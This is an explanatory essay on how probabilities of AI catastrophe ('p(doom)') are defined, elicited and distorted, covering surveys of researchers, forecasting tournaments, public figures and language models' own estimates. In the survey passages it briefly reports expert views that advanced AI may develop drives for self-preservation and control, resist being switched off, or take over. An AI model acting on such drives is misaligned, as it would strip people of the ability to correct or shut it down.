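# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe: how the numbers are elicited, when extreme ones are justified, and how model error changes them

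## What does a stated probability of doom mean?

"P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or some comparably permanent catastrophe. AI researchers had used the term for years before it reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, added that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Axios printed all three statements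 in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to a second Axios article, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). By October, the economist and columnist Tim Harford was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Few readers will have noticed that the three researchers, who agreed with one another, had named three different deadlines and two different events. Only Hubinger gave a number, and it was for everyone dying, not for the wider set of outcomes Marks had in mind.

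The term "p(doom)" seems to go back to a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in which Tim Tyler wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. Tyler meant the end of the world from any cause. The term later came to refer mainly to AI, and newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known computer scientists began to warn about AI. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, remarked that many people still used it for nuclear war and climate change as well.

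### Which event, by when, and given what

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that experts often make predictions too vague for anyone to hold them to. As Harford describes it, Tetlock addressed this by tying each forecast to something observable and setting a deadline. A p(doom) given only as a number doesn't specify what observable outcome would count as doom, or by when it would have to happen.

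The larger problem is that "doom" can refer to different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or restore a viable civilization, though some people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and has no realistic way to regain it. People in a disempowered world might still be healthy and well fed.

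Philosophers often mean something broader than any of these: the loss of most of the value that the future could have held. This usage usually comes from Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers anything that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An early LessWrong post, *Disambiguating Doom*, gives cases in which one of these events happens without another. A nuclear war could kill billions but leave survivors who rebuild, so that humanity neither dies out nor loses much of its long-run future. An eternal dystopia would destroy most of the future's value without extinction. And if some other species later built something better than humans would have built, human extinction might reduce the future's value fairly little.

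In ordinary conversation, ignoring these distinctions can hide what people disagree about. A commenter under King's essay imagined Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably disempower humanity and both doubt that it will kill everyone. Alice puts the probability of doom at 90% because she counts disempowerment, while Bob puts it at 5% because he counts only death. Each thinks the other has a different forecast, but they actually disagree about whether disempowerment is acceptable in exchange for AI. *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, argues that a person's starting probability for extinction ought to be quite different from their starting probability for disempowerment, so there is no single right starting probability for "doom" to debate. The post also notes that some listeners hear "the probability that we are doomed", meaning that nothing anyone does can help. Speakers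 usually mean only the probability that the bad outcome happens.

Time horizons vary just as much. King lists horizons from five to 200 years, and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills humanity.

Some people state the probability of doom on the condition that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) or superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of them. Hubinger's 10%, as worded, had no such condition. According to the radio station Gaydio, Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that the worry was superintelligence, so the 10% has to account for the chance that superintelligence does not arrive within the decade. Someone who held the same 10%, thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving in that time, and saw no other route to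 extinction would have to say 20% if asked to assume that it arrives in that time.

A probability of doom can also be conditional on policy. Someone may give a much higher probability assuming governments and companies carry on as they are than they would all things considered, because they expect the danger to provoke a response. Phrases like "no change in policy" are ambiguous, because it is hard to say whether a company's voluntary safety testing is part of the present course or a departure from it.

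For a consistent person, widening the event or extending the deadline can never lower the number. Adding a condition can move it either way. Here is an invented case in which all three differences operate at once. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, and that half of this chance falls before the end of 2036. Whenever it arrives, she gives a 25% chance that it promptly kills or permanently disempowers humanity, with the two equally likely. She sees no such danger from lesser systems. Her 25% is an average over policies: 40% if governments and companies keep to their present course, which she thinks has one chance in four, and 20% if they tighten it. (A quarter of 40% plus three quarters of 20% is 25%.) Ana can then truthfully give any of these answers:

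- AI causes human extinction by the end of 2036: 40% × 25% × 50% = **5%**.
- AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100: 80% × 25% = **20%**.
- AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, given superintelligence by 2100 and no change in policy: **40%**.

Ana has not changed her mind between the first answer and the last, but a journalist could print any of her answers as her p(doom). She could look like a moderate or an alarmist depending on which one was printed.

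In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, in a column where other entries refer to extinction or leave the event unspecified. Christiano's 46% was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. His probability of a takeover by AI systems was 22%. Grey and Segerie do warn that many experts give no timeframe and that definitions of doom differ.

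### How a one-off event can have a probability

A p(doom) is a *credence*, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It isn't a measured frequency, because nobody can count how often civilizations survive the invention of superintelligence. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an introductory explainer, compares it to predicting a sports match between two teams that have never met. A spectator can still think team A has a 20% chance of winning, and can act on that by betting on A at odds of 4 to 1 against. A $1 bet at those odds has an expected gain of 0.2 × $4 − 0.8 × $1 = $0, so the spectator considers it fair. On this account, having a credence of 20% means being disposed to find those odds fair.

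A second method compares the event with a known chance. The person imagines an urn of 100 balls, some of them red, and judges whether the event is more or less likely than drawing a red ball blindly. They then change the number of red balls until the two seem equally likely. The percentage of red balls is their credence. For extinction, this method has an advantage over betting, because someone who bet on extinction and won could not collect the money.

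The betting picture also explains why credences have to obey the rules of probability, even though they are matters of personal judgement. Suppose someone gives 8% to extinction from AI by 2036 but only 5% to extinction or disempowerment from AI by 2100, although the first event is part of the second. By those credences, $8 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 on the first event, and $5 for one that pays $100 on the second. If a bookmaker sells this person the first ticket and buys the second from them, the person loses $3 immediately. They can't win it back, because whenever the first ticket pays them $100, they owe the bookmaker $100 on the second.

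Stating a number is useful even for people who distrust precision. *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" could mean below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another. It also concedes that the numbers drift with whatever a person happens to be thinking about that day. Axios suggested that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. An aircraft engineer has test data and crash records to support such a figure, which a p(doom) lacks. For a decision, though, the public's reading is the right one if the 10% is sincere. A person who finds 9 to 1 odds against catastrophe fair should weigh the risk as they would weigh a 10% chance from an urn. A speaker who only means "I have no idea" should not say 10%.

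### Odds and log-odds

Percentages can obscure large differences near 0% and 100%. A rise in p(doom) from 99% to 99.9% is the same number of percentage points as a rise from 50% to 50.9%, but it cuts the chance of survival to a tenth of what it was. *Odds* make this difference clear. They are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p), so 20% is 0.25, or 1 to 4. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, here to base 10. The survival credence in the table is 1 − p(doom), the probability a person gives to humanity surviving.

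| p(doom) | Survival credence | Odds of doom | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 99% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | +0.95 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 | +2.00 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 to 1 | +3.00 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 9,999 to 1 | +4.00 |

Log-odds are useful because evidence multiplies odds. An observation nine times more likely in worlds headed for doom than in worlds headed for survival raises a person's probability of doom from 10% to 50%. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes an observation about ten times more likely in worlds headed for doom, so the increase of 0.9 percentage points requires slightly more evidence than the increase of 40. Public estimates span the table. Herb Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites 99.99% from the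 computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Grey and Segerie list the AI researcher Yann LeCun below 0.01%. These odds differ by a factor of about a hundred million. The table excludes probabilities of exactly 0% and 100% because their log-odds are infinite.

### What makes a probability a good one

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the things they call 10% likely happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one outcome cannot establish it. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything useful. For example, someone who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated.

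A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, and so can reward knowledge as well as calibration. Write p for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are:

- Brier score: (p − o)², where lower is better.
- Logarithmic score: ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

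Both are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster's credence is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. Scoring by the plain distance between p and o lacks this property. A forecaster whose credence is 10% then expects a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8p, which is smallest at p = 0. Under that rule, anyone whose credence is below 50% gets the best expected score by stating zero.

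The two proper rules treat extreme forecasts differently. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another 0.01%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, and a forecaster who had said 0% would score minus infinity. Which rule someone prefers depends on how much they think the difference between "very unlikely" and "practically impossible" should count, and for p(doom) that difference matters a lot.

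Scoring rules treat a probability as a single number, but that number can combine two kinds of uncertainty. For example, the chance of rolling five sixes in a row with a fair die is 1 in 7,776, or about 0.013%. That figure fully accounts for uncertainty about how the die will land, but not for the possibility that the die is unfair. If there is a 1% chance that the die always lands on six, the probability of five sixes rises to about 1%, nearly eighty times the first figure, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the die.

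That second kind of doubt is *model error*, the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is mistaken. Ana's 20% reflects her uncertainty about when superintelligence arrives and whether people can control it. It doesn't account for the possibility that she overlooked a route to disaster, or a reason why disaster cannot happen. King says people misread one another partly because some report their "inside view", the figure their own reasoning produces, while others report a figure adjusted for the chance that their reasoning is wrong.

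## What numbers do surveys, tournaments and public figures give?

Researchers who publish on machine learning typically put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at about 5%. Forecasters with the best track records put extinction well below 1%. People who work on preventing such a catastrophe put extinction or disempowerment at about 25%. These figures are medians from groups that were recruited differently and answered different questions, so disagreement accounts for only part of the gaps between them.

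### Machine-learning researchers

The 5% comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed results in October 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

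Nearly every respondent answered two questions about the worst outcomes. One told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among its possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other, which the organizers picked at random from three versions, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives these results:

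| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

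The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. On the question with 1,321 answers, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Oddly, the numbers in the third row are higher than those in the second, even though losing control of AI is only one way to reach the second row's outcome. But different people answered the two questions, and the wording probably affected their answers.

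AI Impacts also asked the questions in the second and third rows in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the medians were the same. Between the two surveys, respondents' combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The medians can stay the same despite that change because the questions have no deadline, and an earlier arrival doesn't by itself make the outcome worse. The survey's figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

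Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the organizers paid respondents, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts can't account for that figure.

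This last check doesn't account for people who refused because they consider the whole subject silly. A tiny informal poll suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents may have declined because of their opinions. Suppose they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The survey would then be missing zeros from 8.5% of everyone invited (a tenth of 85%), and the corrected median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts reports is also 5%. Such refusals would have to be more common than the poll suggested to change the median.

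*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind such different answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements but gave no probabilities. Those who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Another group expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

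The two camps overlap more than one might expect from their labels. Of respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% could easily hold both views.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it at all, which doesn't fit the 63% figure. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read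 about the subject, so the worry could come before the knowledge. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, going by Field's percentages, and most of them came through a single fellowship.

### Superforecasters and specialists

A *superforecaster* is someone with a top record in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within about two years. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and general existential risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the tournament's public data contain answers on AI extinction from 88 superforecasters, so the two counts are probably swapped.

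The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then discussed and revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organizers combined these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team read the arguments another team had written, and participants could revise their forecasts once more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the organizers offered money for persuading others.

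The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median probabilities that AI would cause this were as follows, with a separate sample of the general public for comparison:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| General public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Some of the superforecasters' optimism came from doubting that very capable AI would arrive. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their figure for 2100 more than quadrupled when the organizers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence or something comparably transformative arrives by 2070. That puts it above 1.5%, about half the figure the AI experts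 gave without that assumption. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither row should be read as either group's current view.

Participants who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for biological threats and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how fragile people think civilization is, as well as from what they believe about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but near-term forecasts much like everyone else's. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

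The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, since spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is more normal for superforecasters than for professors. Nobody tested this, but if it is true, it would push the experts' median up.

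Superforecasters also have a selection problem. They earned the title on short-run questions, where "nothing dramatic happens" is often the right answer, and the habit of giving that answer could mislead them about an unprecedented technology. Another commenter pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the platform Metaculus both have strong records and give higher AI risk than the average superforecaster, so skill at forecasting doesn't necessarily lead to an estimate as low as 0.38%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's experts and superforecasters have done about equally well on the short-run questions that have resolved since 2022.

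The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of 339 experts, which it launched in June 2025 and introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Respondents considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance in the slow scenario and a 10% chance in the rapid one.

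In the 2022 tournament, without assuming rapid progress, the AI experts gave a 12% probability to a catastrophe of the same size, and the superforecasters gave 2.13%. It's a little surprising that the newer panel gave a lower probability than the earlier experts, since it answered after four years of fast progress and assumed rapid progress. Recruitment may explain the difference, since only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022.

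Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts on at least one question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. These results suggest that superforecasters do expect serious accidents. Their disagreement with experts, in 2022 at least, was over whether AI would kill a large share of humanity.

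Some larger estimates are for a looser sense of "catastrophe". In late 2025 a group at MIT and the University of Queensland polled 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. One of the 18 is false information, which Scribner shows at 12.8%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, even assuming rapid AI progress. If both groups meant the same kind of event, their estimates would differ by a factor of ten or more, so the experts in the MIT poll were probably thinking of events that kill far fewer than 800 million people.

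### Disagreement within groups

Medians differ far less than individual forecasts do. A 2026 reanalysis of the tournament's raw data plotted every forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding answers of exactly 0%, the highest superforecaster forecast was 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. For 2030, the experts' highest forecast was about 10 billion times their lowest.

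Two outliers can produce a range that wide, so a trimmed range is more informative. The middle 90% of forecasts from experts and superforecasters combined, again omitting zeros, ran from about one in a million to 37%. The top of that range is still nearly 400,000 times the bottom.

Ratios also exaggerate some of these disagreements. People who say one in a billion and one in a million differ by a factor of a thousand, but both would probably ignore the risk of extinction from AI. People who say 0.4% and 4% differ only by a factor of ten, but they could easily disagree about how much a government should spend on prevention. Most of the eleven orders of magnitude separate people who would make much the same decisions. It matters more in practice that the superforecasters and experts also include people at 1%, 10% and 40%.

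In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others skeptical of it, for a longer discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. For severe negative effects on humanity from AI within the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The ratio between the two groups' medians was therefore more than 160 on the first question and about 1.3 on the second. The second question also includes milder outcomes, so the longer period can't explain the whole change. Still, many people who appear to dismiss AI risk seem to doubt mainly that the harm will be so severe so soon.

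### People who work on the risk

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey about AI risk and let the organizers share their answers. The summit is a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which is also the typical answer among machine-learning researchers.

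Respondents meant different things by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another didn't count a future in which humans deliberately hand over to successors who share many of their values. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), an earlier survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, reported a median of 30% for a third outcome, in which the future is drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems failed to do what their makers intended.

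These numbers would be high even if the people who gave them had no special insight, because few people spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 900 think the risk is 2% and 100 think it is 30%. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second go to work on AI safety, the field will have 18 people who say 2% and 40 who say 30%. The field's median estimate will be 30%, compared with 2% for all 1,000 researchers, even if nobody learned anything about the risk by joining.

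The invitation list narrows the sample further. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent supporters of those ideas to read. The organizers accepted the point about selection but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. Another critic said a fair sample of the field's leading thinkers would need to include several schools of thought, such as academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI development.

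Selection makes the summit attendees' agreement weak evidence, because people who disagreed would mostly have gone to work on something else. It doesn't show that the 25% is wrong. The 100 worried researchers in the example might be the ones who have understood the problem, and the attendees have surely thought about it for longer than most machine-learning researchers.

### Public figures

Numbers from individuals get more attention than survey medians and are harder to interpret. In August 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CNN that the chance was between 10% and 20%, and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In September, Scribner also listed Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*,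 the blogger Scott Alexander contrasted his own estimate of 33% for extinction from AI with the tournament's much lower figures.

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9% for extinction by that route, so quoting the 35% as the probability of extinction would overstate this risk about fourfold.

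Numbers also change as others repeat them. Field's survey paper gives Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% as 99%, which makes the chance of survival a hundred times higher. Lists put Yann LeCun below 0.01%, but he did not supply that figure. He has said that AI extinction is less likely than extinction by an asteroid, which would put it under about one in a million this century. More recently he called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which allows a much higher probability. Anyone who gives a percentage for LeCun has had to choose a comparison and convert it to a number.

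LeCun's reluctance is typical of skeptics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, has called extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a number. Some skeptics argue on principle that nobody should publish such numbers, because the evidence behind them is too weak to act on. The philosopher David Thorstad did give one in 2021, 0.00002% by 2070, and readers on LessWrong reacted with disbelief. At least a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters went lower still, but their forecasts are in a data file that few people have opened. Any list of quotable p(doom)s therefore leaves out many of the lowest ones, and its average will overstate the risk that informed people see.

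### Language models

The newest respondents are AI systems. On November 6, 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 researchers' survey, word for word, five times at each available reasoning setting. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When the models were asked for the most likely cause, 88% of answers were loss of control over AI.

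The models' answers vary much less than the human researchers', which ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include the published surveys, and their developers then adjusted how they respond to sensitive questions. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

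If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The true correlation is unknown, but models trained on so much of the same text probably make many of the same errors, so adding another hundred would barely improve the average.

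Copying doesn't obviously explain two of Kauk's results. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7% at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the most expensive. Giving models more room to reason hardly changed their best guess but raised the upper end of their stated range. The more capable models' higher answers might reflect a better understanding of AI, or greater absorption of writing by people who worry about it, and Kauk's data can't separate the two. One test would be to train a model on text with every published estimate removed and then ask it the same question.

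## How much does the way of asking change the answer?

Changing the format of the question lowered estimates of the chance of extinction from AI among members of the public from 2% to one in 30 million. The result comes from a survey of 912 college graduates, run alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise for superforecasters and experts. The respondents were largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the project. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI.

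The organizers then showed the same sample a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time they asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. (Some retellings mistakenly give the AI figure as the one for all causes.) The first median fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by 600,000. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

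The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the scale and the examples changed together. The respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new list as a hint that their first answer was too high. One reader of the tournament report proposed a way to separate the effect of the scale from that of the examples. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the rare events, with lightning at 0.0003%. Another would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing common ones, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group should give smaller numbers than the second if the examples matter more, and larger numbers if the scale does.

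### Reference points

*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even if that number is uninformative. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described a further test in which the organizers removed the rarest events from the list. Several respondents then picked the lowest probability that remained.

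Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, they are ranking the risk against the items on the list ("as unlikely as anything you've shown me"), and whoever wrote the list chose the number. It would then be a mistake to quote 1 in 30 million as the public's considered view, just as it may be a mistake to quote 2%.

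Reference points can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez said less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess, but the reference point helped because Rodriguez knew something about how the two risks compare.

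It's much harder to compare extinction with lightning. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that unique risks have no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to calculate how often the outcome occurs. Flood deaths do have one, and an American's risk of dying in a flood is 1 in 8 million per year, or about 1 in 100,000 over an 80-year life. An organizer could truthfully list either figure as an example, and people who anchor on the list would give quite different answers about AI depending on which figure they saw.

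The tournament's participants may have anchored too. Their background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. One critic suspected that the experts, whose median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, had been reluctant to stray far from 5%. A participant who had put the risk at 22% thought the material kept some people's estimates low, because it presented about 10% as the pessimists' position and nobody wanted to look crazier than that. Both explanations are guesses, and the list can't have determined the answers by itself, because the superforecasters read it too and gave a median of 0.38%.

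### Small probabilities on a percentage scale

Most people rarely need percentages below 1%. They hear "60%" about elections and rain, and "one in a million" about lotteries. Karger recalled a podcast on which a New York Times journalist pressed Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI causes human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and, in Karger's paraphrase, answered "maybe like 15%". Someone who wants to say "unlikely, but not impossible" may choose 15% or 2% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds, without noticing any conflict.

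*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews psychology experiments in which people overestimate the probability of rare events, underestimate that of very likely ones and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. One cause is that errors near the end of a scale have room to go in only one direction, which Jonathan Baron and colleagues named the end-of-scale effect in 2014. If ten people all believe the risk is 0.1%, and nine report it correctly but one carelessly writes 10%, the mean is 1.09%, nearly eleven times what everyone believes. A careless answer in the other direction could not offset this error, because the lowest possible answer is 0%.

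The median in this example is still 0.1%. Occasional slips can therefore help explain why the mean in the 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers was 16% while the median was 5%, though sincere pessimists would produce the same gap. To raise a median, about half the respondents have to err upward. That could easily happen in a public survey if most people treat 1% or 2% as the smallest number worth writing down.

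The "1 in X" scale has the opposite weakness. Respondents can add as many zeros as they like, and few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion. Anyone who sincerely believed the public's second answer would have to think extinction from AI by 2100 is a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. It's hard to see what evidence could have persuaded the typical respondent of that.

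### Naming a cause

Wording also affects researchers' estimates, though by a factor of about two in the cases known so far. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% when the question gave "future AI advances" as the cause and 10% when it gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

The broader version includes loss of control, so a consistent person can't give the narrower one a higher probability. Each respondent saw a randomly chosen version, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. Sampling error is unlikely to explain why the narrower version got higher answers. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 standard errors, and the 2022 survey had produced the same two medians.

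No researcher saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. But the two medians contradict each other if they are read as the beliefs of the field, because the probability for all routes (5%) can't be lower than the probability for loss of control alone (10%). A journalist who quotes either number is choosing between them, usually without knowing it.

One explanation is *unpacking*. Spelling out how an event might happen often makes it seem more likely, because people judge probability partly by how easily they can picture a route to the outcome. In a study Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US–Soviet relations than a second group gave to a break in relations for any reason. Mentioning loss of control may have the same effect as mentioning the invasion,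 because it brings to mind a vivid story that "AI advances" doesn't.

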